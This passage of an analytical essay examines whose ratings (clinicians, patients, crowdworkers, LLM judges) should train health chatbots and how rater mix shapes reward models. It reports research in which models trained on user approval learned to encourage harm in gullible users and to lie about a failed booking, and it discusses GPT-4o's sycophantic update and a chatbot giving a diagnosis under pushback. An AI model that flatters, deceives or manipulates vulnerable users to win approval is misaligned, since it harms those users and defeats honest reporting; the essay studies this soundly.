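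The remaining disagreements were often extreme. In 63 of the 229 mismatched pairs, one clinician chose best practice and the other chose high potential for harm. The scoring makes this likely because a single item can decide the category. For example, one clinician may think the chatbot should have asked the user directly about suicidal thoughts, while another thinks an earlier question covered it. Their ratings can then fall at opposite ends of the scale even if they agree about everything else in the conversation.

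### Agreement by rule

A tighter rubric removes some disagreements and overrides others. If two clinicians disagree about whether a chatbot gave a 24-hour crisis line, they can check the answer again, because that is a matter of fact. Psychiatrists A and C disagreed about a matter of judgment, whether a chatbot should remind users that it is an AI. Under the VERA-MH rubric, a chatbot that gives no such reminder is rated suboptimal but with low potential for harm. A might find this too strict and C too lenient, but their ratings would still agree because both had followed the instructions, not because either had changed their mind.

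Settling a question by rule can be reasonable. Hospitals do it whenever they adopt a protocol, and a predictable response may serve a person in crisis better than one that depends on which psychiatrist rated the training data. Spring Health based its rules on research and clinical guidelines, and invited comments from outside experts and people with lived experience. The rules are also public, so anyone can dispute them.

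An alpha of 0.77 is evidence that trained clinicians can apply the rubric consistently, but not that they agree with it. To test agreement, researchers could ask clinicians from elsewhere which conversations they consider dangerous before showing them the rubric, then compare their judgments with the rubric's results.

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests written rules on a harder task, judging how chatbots respond to simulated users aged 13 to 17 on subjects that range from suicide and abuse to medication and romantic attachment to the chatbot. Clinicians helped refine the 22 criteria over 11 rounds of review, discussion and scoring. But when ten clinicians rated 30 conversations, with three rating each conversation, their agreement (alpha) was only 0.55.

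Much of the disagreement was about whether a criterion applied to a conversation. The clinicians also had trouble telling a partly met criterion from a missed one, and they struggled to balance asking about risk against introducing worries that the teenager hadn't raised. Calibration sessions reduced their differences but didn't remove them, and the group came to think that the "ground truth of clinical safety" can be quite subjective. Mock and colleagues attribute this to the clinicians' varied specialties, workplaces and training.

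The clinicians in this project worked in schools, hospitals, community services and private practice, and they judged many more subjects than those at Spring Health. Both differences would tend to lower agreement. So 0.77 may be close to the highest agreement clinicians can reach when they judge one narrow subject and share an employer. The comparison is rough, because the two projects used different categories and the researchers revised the SAFE-Teen criteria after these sessions.

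Whoever writes such criteria strongly influences which chatbots look safe. When an LLM judge applied the 22 criteria to 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots, the failure rate was 43.3%. It was 24.9% with added instructions that the user was a teenager and that safety came first. A clinician who disagreed about when a criterion applies would get different figures from the same conversations.

Raters also need to see more than one reply. In one conversation, a 16-year-old with nightmares about an aunt who used to hit them asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 whether this was PTSD. The chatbot kept declining to say as the teenager repeated the question, but eventually replied that PTSD was likely. A rater who saw only the first reply would have missed this, whatever their training. Across the chatbots, the failure rate on the rule against diagnosing mental health conditions rose by 11.8 percentage points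 when the teenager pushed back.

### Whose warnings to act on

Clinicians are probably best placed to catch dangerous information and missing warnings, and with training they can apply written safety rules consistently. They are less reliable judges of how direct, explicit or cautious a chatbot should be with a suicidal user. One clinician's verdict on this may mostly reflect their own outlook, so a developer needs several clinicians from different specialties and employers, and should record their reasons.

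A majority vote is a poor way to combine their warnings. In the VERA-MH validation, when two clinicians rated a chatbot as following best practice and a third rated it as potentially harmful, it counted as following best practice. Anything only the third clinician had noticed was lost. Jafari and colleagues suggest treating such splits as a signal to have a person review the answer or to make the system more cautious, which takes time but keeps the warning.

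Reviewers should recheck any answer a lay rater flags, but they shouldn't assume that unflagged answers are safe. Patients can report dangers that arise from how they interpret an answer. For example, a woman with diabetes might take "have something sugary when you feel shaky" as advice to snack all day, which her doctor may never think of. Patients also know when a reply would make them close the chat, while clinicians can only guess. B counted closing the chat as a failure.

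Caregivers may know that a chatbot has endorsed a false account of events. If the woman's husband was at the appointment and heard the doctor spend twenty minutes on her options, he can tell that it is unfair to call the doctor lazy, which a counsellor reading the chat could not. None of these studies tested patients or caregivers on such tasks, so a developer would have to check how reliably they do them.

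Crowdworkers can probably check for obvious features, such as whether an answer includes a crisis number, if told to look for them. They are a poor safeguard against endorsement, since they missed two in five of the clearest cases even with a rubric. LLM judges may do better. The two that Chi and colleagues used agreed with the trained raters' average on endorsement at 0.63 and 0.65, compared with 0.41 for the lay raters, although that average came from only two people.

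## Does a vulnerable person's approval show that an answer helped?

Most of the feedback a chatbot company can collect comes from users rating their own conversations with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Suppose the woman with diabetes gives a thumbs-up to the warm answer, which tells her that her doctor hasn't listened and that she is right to wait. People disagree about how much her rating should count.

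On one view, the patient's approval shows that the answer helped. She is an adult and it is her body, so a developer who discounts her rating because she is ill is using her illness as a reason not to listen to her. On the other view, the answer appeals to her because she fears needles, and people who are frightened, lonely or dependent may give high ratings to answers that keep them that way.

Part of the dispute arises because people use "approval" and "benefit" loosely. Approval in the moment is what she feels when she finishes reading. Approval on reflection is what she would say months later, once she knew how waiting affects blood sugar and had seen how she acted on the advice. Measured benefit is a change in something other than her opinion of the answer, such as her blood sugar or her level of distress. She might like the answer tonight and regret it by spring. Or she might still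 think the delay was right because it got her through her daughter's wedding without injections, in which case she and her clinic would disagree about what counts as a benefit.

For *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude without seeing the text themselves. They searched for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, with value judgments that weren't their own, or with actions at odds with their values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received more thumbs-ups than average. Some users who had sent messages that Claude wrote for them later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers mostly measured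 the potential for harm rather than harm itself, and they acknowledge that the ratings might reflect a lasting wish to let someone else decide, which need not be a mistake.

Approval can also fade. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues altered a Llama model's internal activations to make it friendlier or colder. About 2,000 British adults then talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the first conversation, participants found the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. Participants also became sadder about the conversations ending, especially with the friendly versions, and their psychological and social health showed no discernible benefit after the four weeks. A developer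 who trained on first-day ratings would overestimate how much people would like a friendly model a month later.

By contrast, participants rated the friendly and cold versions about equally helpful throughout the month. Asking people whether an answer helped may therefore be less misleading than asking whether they liked it, but a thumbs-up could mean either.

### Training on users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models directly on the approval of users simulated by language models, to see what the trained models would learn. The researchers trained each model to imitate conversations that earned strong approval and avoid those that earned strong disapproval, then repeated the cycle with the newly trained model. The main model was Llama 3 8B, a small open model that had already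 undergone safety training.

In the therapy setting, simulated users wrote that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs again. When all of them rewarded encouragement, the model began to encourage drug use, theft and violence within a few rounds of training. The researchers then cut the share of users who rewarded harmful encouragement to as little as 2%, and gave those users background descriptions hinting that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harm with those users and to answer nearly everyone else appropriately. It did this even when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility, because it used other differences between the users as cues.

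Suppose 2% of users approve only of harmful answers and 98% approve only of good ones. A model that gives everyone good answers gets 98% approval, but one that tells the two groups apart can get 100% by giving the 2% harmful answers. If approval is the only reward, training pushes the model towards giving harmful answers to the people who are easiest to harm.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the problem, as the model trained with 2% of such users scored the same as the original. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Having GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations before training worked better, but not in every setting. In one, a booking tool failed and the model learned to tell users that it had booked their trip. With the filter, the model stopped lying about the booking but learned to talk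 users out of travelling.

The users were simulated, and the researchers designed the vulnerable ones to reward harmful answers, so the 2% is not an estimate of how many real patients would do so. The models were also small and are now old. The experiment is still relevant to the choice of raters because, as Williams and colleagues point out, a model usually has no information about the paid rater who will mark its answer, so training can only teach it what pleases raters on average. When a user rates her own conversation, the model has everything she has written about herself.

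OpenAI saw a milder version of the problem with real users. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update included several changes, one of which was a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the ratings had probably amplified the shift. The model's memory of earlier chats also made the sycophancy worse in some cases.

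Before the release, automated tests looked good and users in a small trial liked the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. They were experienced model designers, not clinicians, and they worried more about tone than about sycophancy, for which the company had no release test. OpenAI followed the users' judgement and released the model, which it later called "the wrong call". In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

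Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, went further in a comment quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, calling it risky to include thumbs-up data at all. OpenAI considers the signal often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. These positions are compatible. A patient who rejects an answer is reporting a problem that somebody can look into, even if it is only that the answer frightened her. A thumbs-up is harder to act on because a patient can give one for flattery as well as for a good answer.

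### What agreement does to people's judgment

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how often models agree with users and what effects that agreement has. Among answers that explicitly took a side, they calculated the share that affirmed what the user had done or planned to do. Across 11 models from 2025 or earlier, answers did this 49% more often than human replies. On Reddit posts whose writers the forum's community had judged to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

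The second part consisted of three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight turns. The chatbot endorsed what roughly half of them had done and disapproved of what the others had done. The table shows how much higher or lower the average ratings were among people whose actions it endorsed, on scales that go up to 7.

| Rating after the conversation | Difference when the chatbot endorsed the user |
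|---|---|
| How far the participant was in the right | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or otherwise repair things | −0.49 |
| Quality of the chatbot's answers | +0.46 |
| Trust in the chatbot's ability | +0.43 |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | +0.61 |

A company that looked only at the last four rows would choose the endorsing chatbot. In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute, read one reply and then wrote to the other person. Half of those who read an endorsing reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of those who read a disapproving one.

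One of these experiments also varied the tone of the reply. A warm, human-like style made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, whereas endorsement changed both. This supports having raters judge warmth and endorsement separately. Making a chatbot colder in response to the *Science* results would remove something that did no measurable harm in this experiment.

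The experiments had no neutral chatbot, so they can't show how much of each difference came from endorsement and how much from disapproval. People may simply have disliked being told off. The researchers also heard only the participants' accounts of their own conflicts, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. For a woman whose partner controls her money, feeling more sure of herself and less inclined to make amends could be an improvement. Cheng and colleagues measured intentions rather than actions, but *Tailored to you* (2026) cites research in which people reported following a chatbot's advice on health, careers and relationships after talking to it for 20 minutes.

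Models have changed since the *Science* study. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a 2026 analysis in which Anthropic's automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance, and in 25% of those about relationships. Anthropic counted something different from the *Science* team, so comparing their figures can't establish how much models have improved.

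The effects appeared in ordinary adults and held up after the researchers accounted for demographics, personality and familiarity with AI. Illness or distress might make them stronger, but nobody tested this. If healthy people also prefer the chatbot that agrees with them, the problem with approval comes from judging answers about oneself, and a cardiologist asking about her own divorce would be exposed to it too. A patient who rates somebody else's conversation isn't the one being flattered, though she could still miss the flattery, as crowdworkers often did.

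### Trials that measured results

To find out whether liking an answer goes with benefiting from it, researchers have to measure both. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) came close to doing this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a trial in *Nature Medicine*. They randomly assigned 1,298 British adults to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Participants read descriptions of medical problems that someone might have at home. For each, they chose a level of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered.

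When given the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better at choosing the level of care than the people without an assigned chatbot, and were worse at naming conditions.

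Information got lost in both directions between participants and models. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message left out something the model needed. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds or more of all conversations, but participants often left it out of their final answer. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes two people given the same scenario, a bleed around the brain. One told GPT-4o that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and it sent them to emergency care. The other wrote of a "terrible headache" and got advice to rest in a dark room, which could have killed a real patient. Both had mentioned a stiff neck, which a clinician reading the chat would probably have noticed. A patient might well have been grateful for the advice to rest and followed it.

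Bean and colleagues asked participants how much they trusted language models and whether they would recommend them, but their main analysis doesn't show whether people who gave higher ratings chose correctly more often. The trial used models from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking users for missing information.

The 2025 trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot developed at Dartmouth College, measured symptoms and satisfaction in 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. About half used Therabot for four weeks while the rest waited. According to Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau's *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, users rated their satisfaction at 5.30 out of 7, and their bond with the chatbot was similar to what patients report with outpatient therapists. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational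 Therabot Trial* (2026) reports that symptoms fell by an average of 51% for depression and 31% for anxiety, and that eating disorder concerns fell by 19%.

People liked Therabot and, on average, got better. But Heinz and colleagues report satisfaction and improvement as separate averages, so their results don't show whether those who liked it most improved most. The waiting group had no chatbot to rate, and nobody compared a well-liked version with a less popular one.

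According to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025), depression scores fell by 6.13 points with Therabot and by 2.63 points on the waiting list. About 43% of the average improvement with Therabot might therefore have happened anyway (2.63/6.13). A user who felt better after a month could sincerely credit the chatbot with all of her improvement, but she couldn't work out by reflection how much of it the chatbot had caused.

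Two features of the trial limit what it shows about approval. The developers trained Therabot on therapist–patient dialogues that experts wrote for the purpose, so its popularity didn't come from training on users' ratings. Staff also stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as expressions of suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate responses. A chatbot that people like and that helps them under supervision might do worse without it, and the researchers warn against use without clinicians' oversight.

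Participants' ratings of a physical activity coach may not have matched its results. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, built three versions of a coaching chatbot on GPT-4o that differed only in empathy. One was instructed not to be empathetic, one used the model's ordinary manner, and one responded to cues such as self-criticism as health professionals do. Participants switched versions each week for six weeks and had trouble telling them apart.

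They rated the version without empathy slightly higher than the most empathetic one for usefulness (4.06 against 3.87 out of 5) and for relieving stress (3.72 against 3.22). But their intention to follow the advice and their confidence that they could do so each rose faster with the most empathetic version, by 0.011 points a day, or less than a tenth of a point a week. Over a typical week, daily steps rose by 99 with the most empathetic version and fell by 96 with the unempathetic one, but the margins of error were around a thousand steps, so there may have been no difference.

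People appeared to prefer the coach that helped them less, but the data are too weak to establish this. The analysis included only 13 of the 33 people who started, and 16 of the others had dropped out before trying all three versions. The participants were young, mostly women, and had no particular illness, and they counted their own steps. The study is a good reason to measure behaviour alongside ratings, but it is weak evidence that patients give higher ratings to answers that help them less.

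### The patients' reply

Patients can reply that other people's ratings don't measure outcomes either. A physician who gives an answer 9 points out of 11 is predicting that it will help a reader, and none of these three trials tested such predictions. The symptom trial gives some reason to doubt them. Bean and colleagues compared people's results with the models' scores on medical licensing exam questions, and scores above 80% sometimes corresponded to success rates below 20%. Simulated patients were little better at predicting people's results. They did better than real people on average and often struggled with different scenarios. This is a reason for caution when a language model plays the patients, as it did when Beikzadeh and colleagues ranked therapy answers.

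The claim that patients don't know what is good for them also has a poor record. For much of the twentieth century, many doctors hid cancer diagnoses from patients because they believed the truth would harm them. American psychiatry classed homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973, and a professional could treat a gay person's contentment with their life as part of the illness. In both cases, professionals were confident but wrong about what their patients would choose if they knew the facts. Discounting a patient's rating because she is distressed risks the same mistake, and may also be an epistemic injustice.

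Sharma and colleagues partly agree, though they worry a great deal about approval. They think each person must discover their own values, and argue that an AI that substitutes its own judgment of what matters can disempower people, even with good intentions. They don't treat deferring to someone else as harmful in itself.

This history is a strong argument against overruling patients' aims, but a much weaker one for treating their approval as evidence that an answer helped. A woman can be the authority on whether she would accept six months of higher blood sugar in exchange for six months without needles, and still not know she is making that trade because a warm, flattering answer never mentioned the higher blood sugar. Her approval of that answer is little evidence of what she would choose if she knew, so respecting her choice would mean telling her about the trade first.

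Asking the woman again later brings her closer to an informed verdict, but an answer can change the standard by which a person later judges it. Participants in the *Science* experiments often described the endorsing chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". If the woman still believes three months later that her doctor was lazy, she may conclude that the warm answer was right about him.

### Comparing ratings with outcomes

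A trial could test which group's ratings best predict how patients fare. It would need to randomly assign patients to several versions of one chatbot that differ in how much they reassure, endorse and challenge. Without random assignment, a patient whose depression was already lifting might keep improving and also rate the chatbot generously, so her rating would seem to predict a benefit that the chatbot hadn't caused. Participants shouldn't know which version they have. The makers of Woebot, another therapy chatbot, kept this from the 160 participants in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*, who used either a rules-based version or one with generative AI.

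Patients would rate their conversations straight away and again after three months. Clinicians, caregivers, crowdworkers and other patients with the same condition would rate the same conversations without knowing how the patients had fared. The researchers would choose the outcomes in advance with patients' help. For people deciding about insulin, these might be blood sugar, severe episodes of low blood sugar, distress, and progress towards a goal each person named at the start.

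For every pair of versions, a group would earn a point if the one it rated higher also led to better results. Six versions make 15 pairs, and a group that guessed would get about half of them right. The difficulty is measuring the results precisely enough to say which version was better. A common rule for comparing two averages is

people needed per version ≈ 16 / d²

where d is the difference between the averages in standard deviations. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. A difference of 0.5 requires 64 people per version. Two competent chatbots will probably differ by less than a chatbot and a waiting list do, and if d is 0.2 the trial needs 400 people per version, or 2,400 for six. Pairs that differ even less would have to count as ties.

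A group without a chatbot would show whether any version helped at all. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) included such a group, assigning 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or assessments only. Researchers would also have to follow people who stopped using the chatbot, because ratings will be misleadingly high if dissatisfied users leave and only the others are counted. Staff would need to step in when someone was in danger, as they did with Therabot, and to count each intervention as an outcome. Otherwise a dangerous version could look safe because staff had rescued its users.

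Different groups might well be best at predicting different outcomes. If patients' later ratings predicted distress and clinicians' ratings predicted severe low blood sugar, a developer would have evidence for asking each group about the outcome its ratings predicted.

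## What changes in the model when the raters change

Suppose 80% of patients prefer the warm answer to the woman with diabetes, while 80% of clinicians prefer the cooler one. If a developer collects equal numbers of ratings from the two groups, each answer wins half the comparisons and the reward model scores them equally. If the developer instead collects nine patient ratings for every clinician rating, the warm answer wins 74% of comparisons (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), and its reward is higher by ln(74/26), or about 1.05. If the model started out equally likely to give either answer and β is 0.25, the exact solution makes the warm answer about 66 times as likely as the cooler one.

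Nobody in either group has changed their mind about insulin. The second developer may have found patients cheaper to recruit. A developer that spends equally on US physicians at $200 an hour and patients at about $13 gets about 15 hours of patients' ratings for each hour of physicians'. How much each group's values count then depends on the recruiting budget, perhaps without anyone at the company having discussed it.

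Using equal numbers of raters from each group isn't neutral either. When the reward difference between the two answers is zero, training doesn't change the balance between them, so the model keeps its earlier tendency. Neither group asked for that result, just as the average of three psychiatrists' marks can differ from each psychiatrist's own view.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proves that, with enough data, a single reward model learns the average of the preferences of different groups of raters, weighted by each group's share of the ratings. The mismatch between the reward model and a group's own preferences has a lower bound that rises as those preferences become more distinctive and as the group's share shrinks. In one experiment, a majority wanted film reviews to be positive and a minority wanted them to be short. The trained model wrote very positive reviews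 and ignored length, although short, positive reviews would have suited both groups.

### Counting votes without their strength

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects ratings but never reaches the reward model. It includes the rater's identity, mood and circumstances, and whether the instructions asked for helpfulness or safety. They prove that standard preference learning with hidden context ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to each of the alternatives:

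Borda count of A = average, over the other answers B, of P(a rater prefers A to B)

The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. The rule is a majority vote when there are two answers, but its result can go against the majority when there are three or more.

Suppose patients give 60% of the ratings and clinicians 40%, and add a third answer, a referral that only tells the woman to ask her doctor. All the patients rank the warm answer first, the cooler one second and the referral last. All the clinicians rank the cooler answer first, the referral second and the warm answer last, because they would rather she learned nothing than be told to wait. The warm answer beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its Borda count is 60%. The cooler answer beats the warm one 40% of the time and the referral every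 time, so its Borda count is 70%. The cooler answer therefore gets the highest reward, although most raters prefer the warm one, which would get the highest reward if the referral were removed.

So whoever chooses the answers that raters compare also influences the result, even by adding an answer that nobody puts first. The rule gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the patients falsely said they preferred the brush-off to the cooler answer, the cooler answer's count would fall to 40% and the warm one would win. One rater among thousands has little to gain, but an organised group could change the outcome.

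Votes also don't measure how much is at stake for each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which slightly helps most users and badly hurts the few who need it.

A health chatbot could lose a warning in the same way. Suppose 80% of raters live with someone and find a paragraph about low blood sugar at night mildly tedious, so it is worth −1 unit to each of them. The other 20% live alone, and the paragraph is worth 20 units to each of them. Its average value is 3.2 units per person (0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1), but the answer without it wins 80% of the votes and gets a reward 1.39 higher.

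More ratings of the same kind won't solve this, because Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from choices alone, even with unlimited data. A developer would have to ask raters how much the difference between answers matters to them, or record facts such as whether they live alone. The researchers acknowledge that giving strong preferences more weight is also dangerous. For example, it would give more weight to someone who desperately wants a chatbot to approve of stopping treatment.

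Pooling works better when raters differ only by random error. If the error follows the same pattern for every answer, preference learning usually ranks answers by their average value, and extra ratings help. Pooling also takes the least work, since the developer trains one reward model and needn't record who rated what. It becomes hard to defend when groups differ systematically, as the oncologists and cancer patients did.

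### Training on simulated patients' preferences

The psychotherapy study by Beikzadeh and colleagues shows how much the choice of criterion can change a model. Of the 335 people surveyed, 62.7% rated empathy as their top priority in therapy. But all five qualities in the survey averaged between 4.16 and 4.35 out of 5 for importance, so respondents considered the others nearly as important.

The training preferences came from GPT-5 playing these patients. The researchers chose to combine its rankings with a Borda count, which adds up points. They trained several versions of a small open model, Mistral 7B, and compared them with one another, the untrained model and GPT-4o on 600 new posts. For each pair of answers, GPT-5 voted as 50 patients it had not played during training, and the answer with more votes won. The table shows the average share of these comparisons that each trained version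 won.

| Training | Wins on empathy | Wins on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences about empathy only | 93.6% | 47.8% |
| Empathy preferences, adjusted by a safety reward model | 77.6% | 62.6% |
| Empathy and safety preferences in one joint formula | 70.8% | 62.7% |
| Separate empathy and safety models, merged afterwards | 52.5% | 58.4% |
| Imitation of the most empathetic answers | 20.9% | 44.8% |

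Adding safety to the preference training lowered the model's empathy result by 16 percentage points and raised its safety result by about 15. The 47.8% is the share of safety contests the empathy-only model won, not the share of its answers that were safe, and three of its six opponents had been trained on safety. It still ranked above the untrained model on safety, so training on empathy didn't make the model less safe, but it missed an improvement that the other versions achieved.

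The version in the second row used a variant of DPO. For each pair of answers, the safety reward model calculated how much safer the more empathetic answer was. Training then widened the gap between the two further when the empathetic answer was also the safer one, and less when it was riskier. With equal weights, the model behaves as if its reward were

total reward = 0.5 × empathy reward + 0.5 × safety reward

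An answer can therefore gain 3 points on empathy, lose 2 on safety and still score half a point higher overall. Beikzadeh and colleagues write that safety must remain "a hard constraint", but in a weighted sum a large enough gain in empathy can offset a loss of safety.

Their second experiment shows another weakness of the sum. When they trained a model on all five surveyed qualities plus safety, it won 74.1% of its contests overall, as judged by simulated patients. But it won only 52.3% on safety, compared with 46.8% for the untrained model, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. The researchers think the extra criteria divided the training's influence. A developer who adds patients' priorities one at a time could therefore weaken safety unintentionally.

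Six licensed clinicians then compared answers from this six-criteria model and the untrained one on 100 posts. They preferred the trained model's answers on every criterion, though by smaller margins on safety and overall preference. Agreement among them was weak, with a kappa of 0.18 on safety and 0.05 overall, counting ties as a third option. The clinicians never saw answers from the empathy-only model, so their ratings can't show whether clinicians would notice the trade-off between empathy and safety in the table, or approve of it.

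The surveyed patients also didn't judge any answers for training or for the 600-post test. GPT-5 judged the answers for both, so the 93.6% partly measures how well the model learned to match GPT-5's judgments of what patients find empathetic. GPT-5 also made the safety judgments while playing the role of patients. In a separate check, people recruited through Prolific also preferred the six-criteria model to the untrained one, which makes it less likely that the improvement exists only in GPT-5's judgments. But this doesn't show that real patients would choose the empathy-only model as often as the simulated patients did.

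### Experiments with different groups' ratings

No published experiment appears to have compared a model trained on patients' preferences with a copy of the same model trained on clinicians'. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) came closest in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*. They recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany through Prolific to rate answers to messages about gender. They then trained seven models with DPO on one social group's ratings at a time, using the same number of ratings from each group they compared. GPT-4o mini scored the results.

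Models trained on women's ratings were 3.5 percentage points less toxic than those trained on men's. Training on liberals' ratings rather than conservatives' raised emotional awareness by 4.9 points, and training on White rather than Black participants' ratings raised it by 4.6. In each comparison, the model scored worse when trained on ratings from the group that had judged the original answers more favourably. Perhaps generous raters mark fewer answers as bad, so the model learns to avoid less. If so, replacing strict clinicians with more generous crowdworkers could also worsen a model's scores, though nobody has tested this.

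How disagreement between raters was handled made a larger difference than the choice of group. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 24.2 points compared with no training, averaging the ratings reduced it by 22.9, and majority voting by 15.8. Training only on unanimous cases reduced it by 3.9 points and left the models much less to learn from, since raters disagreed on 85% of the answers. Ali and colleagues also found that five-point ratings worked better than yes-or-no ones (24.2 points against 19.8). Developers who reduce every rating to a win or a loss may be discarding useful information even when all the raters come from one group.

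Work on psychotherapists' preferences compares data sets rather than groups of people. *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (Zhang, Eack and Chen, 2025) introduces PsyCoPref, a data set based on seven principles for a good reply to a therapy client, which the researchers wrote with experts in social work and psychiatry. GPT-4o scored answers against the principles, and the researchers turned clear differences in score into more than 34,000 preference pairs for training. Two psychotherapists checked 200 pairs. They agreed with each other on 87% and with GPT-4o's labels on 88.5% on average, but the researchers had already removed pairs with similar scores, which are the hardest to agree on.

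Zhang and colleagues then trained three reward models on 10,000 examples each. The table shows how often each model picked the preferred answer on a test drawn from the therapy data and on a general benchmark.

| Training data | Therapy test | General benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy preferences | 96.3% | 74.5% |
| General preferences | 85.5% | 88.8% |
| Half of each | 95.8% | 89.6% |

The mixture lost almost nothing on either test. This is encouraging for a developer who wants to use therapists' ratings for conversations about distress and other people's ratings for everything else. The result is little evidence of what happens when groups disagree over the same two answers. A reward model can learn different standards for different kinds of message, but it can't rank the warm answer both above and below the cooler one.

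No clients rated the answers, and the seven principles counted equally. An answer marked 1 instead of 5 for avoiding harm therefore loses only 4/7 of a point from its average. Scoring one point higher on each of five other principles would more than make up for that.

To compare patients with clinicians directly, researchers would need both groups to rate the same answers. They could train one copy of a model on patients' ratings, one on clinicians' and one on a mixture, using the same number of ratings for each, and have new patients and new clinicians compare the three models' answers. Repeating each training run with a different random sample of raters would show how much of the difference came from the groups rather than from the individuals recruited.

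### A separate reward for each quality or group

Developers can keep different kinds of judgment apart by training several reward models. In *Quark Medical Alignment*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe how Alibaba does this for a medical model, with separate rewards for correctness, usefulness, compliance with expert rubrics, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and format. The system puts the rewards on a common scale, then adjusts their weights during training, giving more weight to those that signal risk or a weakness and less to those that duplicate others.

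Separate rewards let a developer ask each group about what it can judge. But each reward needs its own data and checks, and someone still has to choose the formula that sets their weights. Weights that change during training also make it harder to tell a patient or a regulator how much users' approval counted.

Xu and colleagues report that experts saw no significant difference in correctness in up to half of the pairs they judged. If the answers in such a pair are also equally safe, patients could choose between them without reducing accuracy. A pooled reward would give clinicians' preferences about writing style in these pairs the same weight as their medical judgment in other pairs.

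A developer could also train a reward model for each group. MaxMin-RLHF, proposed by Chakraborty and colleagues, sorts ratings into groups with similar preferences and trains the chatbot to raise the reward of whichever group is worst off, so a small group can no longer be outvoted. But *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) reports that this method works poorly when the worst-off group is a minority. The paper's alternative learns what the groups' judgments have in common instead of starting afresh for each group, and wins up to 20% more often. This could help when a developer has few ratings from seriously ill people.

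Patients prefer the warm insulin answer to the cooler one by 80 to 20, and clinicians prefer the cooler one by the same margin. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the warm answer's reward is therefore 1.39 above the cooler one's for patients and 1.39 below it for clinicians. The formula fixes only these differences, so each group's zero point is arbitrary, but a rule that protects the worst-off group depends on where the zeros are set. If the cooler answer counts as zero for both groups, the warm one gives clinicians −1.39, and the rule chooses the cooler answer. If the warm answer counts as zero, the cooler one gives patients −1.39, and the rule chooses the warm answer. The developer has to supply a common scale because the ratings don't contain one.

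It is also unclear why clinicians should count as a group that can be badly off. The case for protecting the worst-off group is strongest when every group has to live with the result, and a physician who dislikes the warm answer won't go without insulin because of it. Clinicians' ratings are useful as evidence about what will happen to patients, which is a reason to treat them differently from the preferences of the people affected.

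### Clinicians' limits and patients' choices

One way to treat them differently is to let clinicians say which answers are unsafe and let patients choose among the rest. *Safe RLHF* (2023) provides much of the machinery. It trains one model on judgments of helpfulness, which gives each answer a reward, and another on judgments of harm, which gives it a cost. The chatbot then learns to earn

the highest average reward, provided that the average cost ≤ a chosen limit

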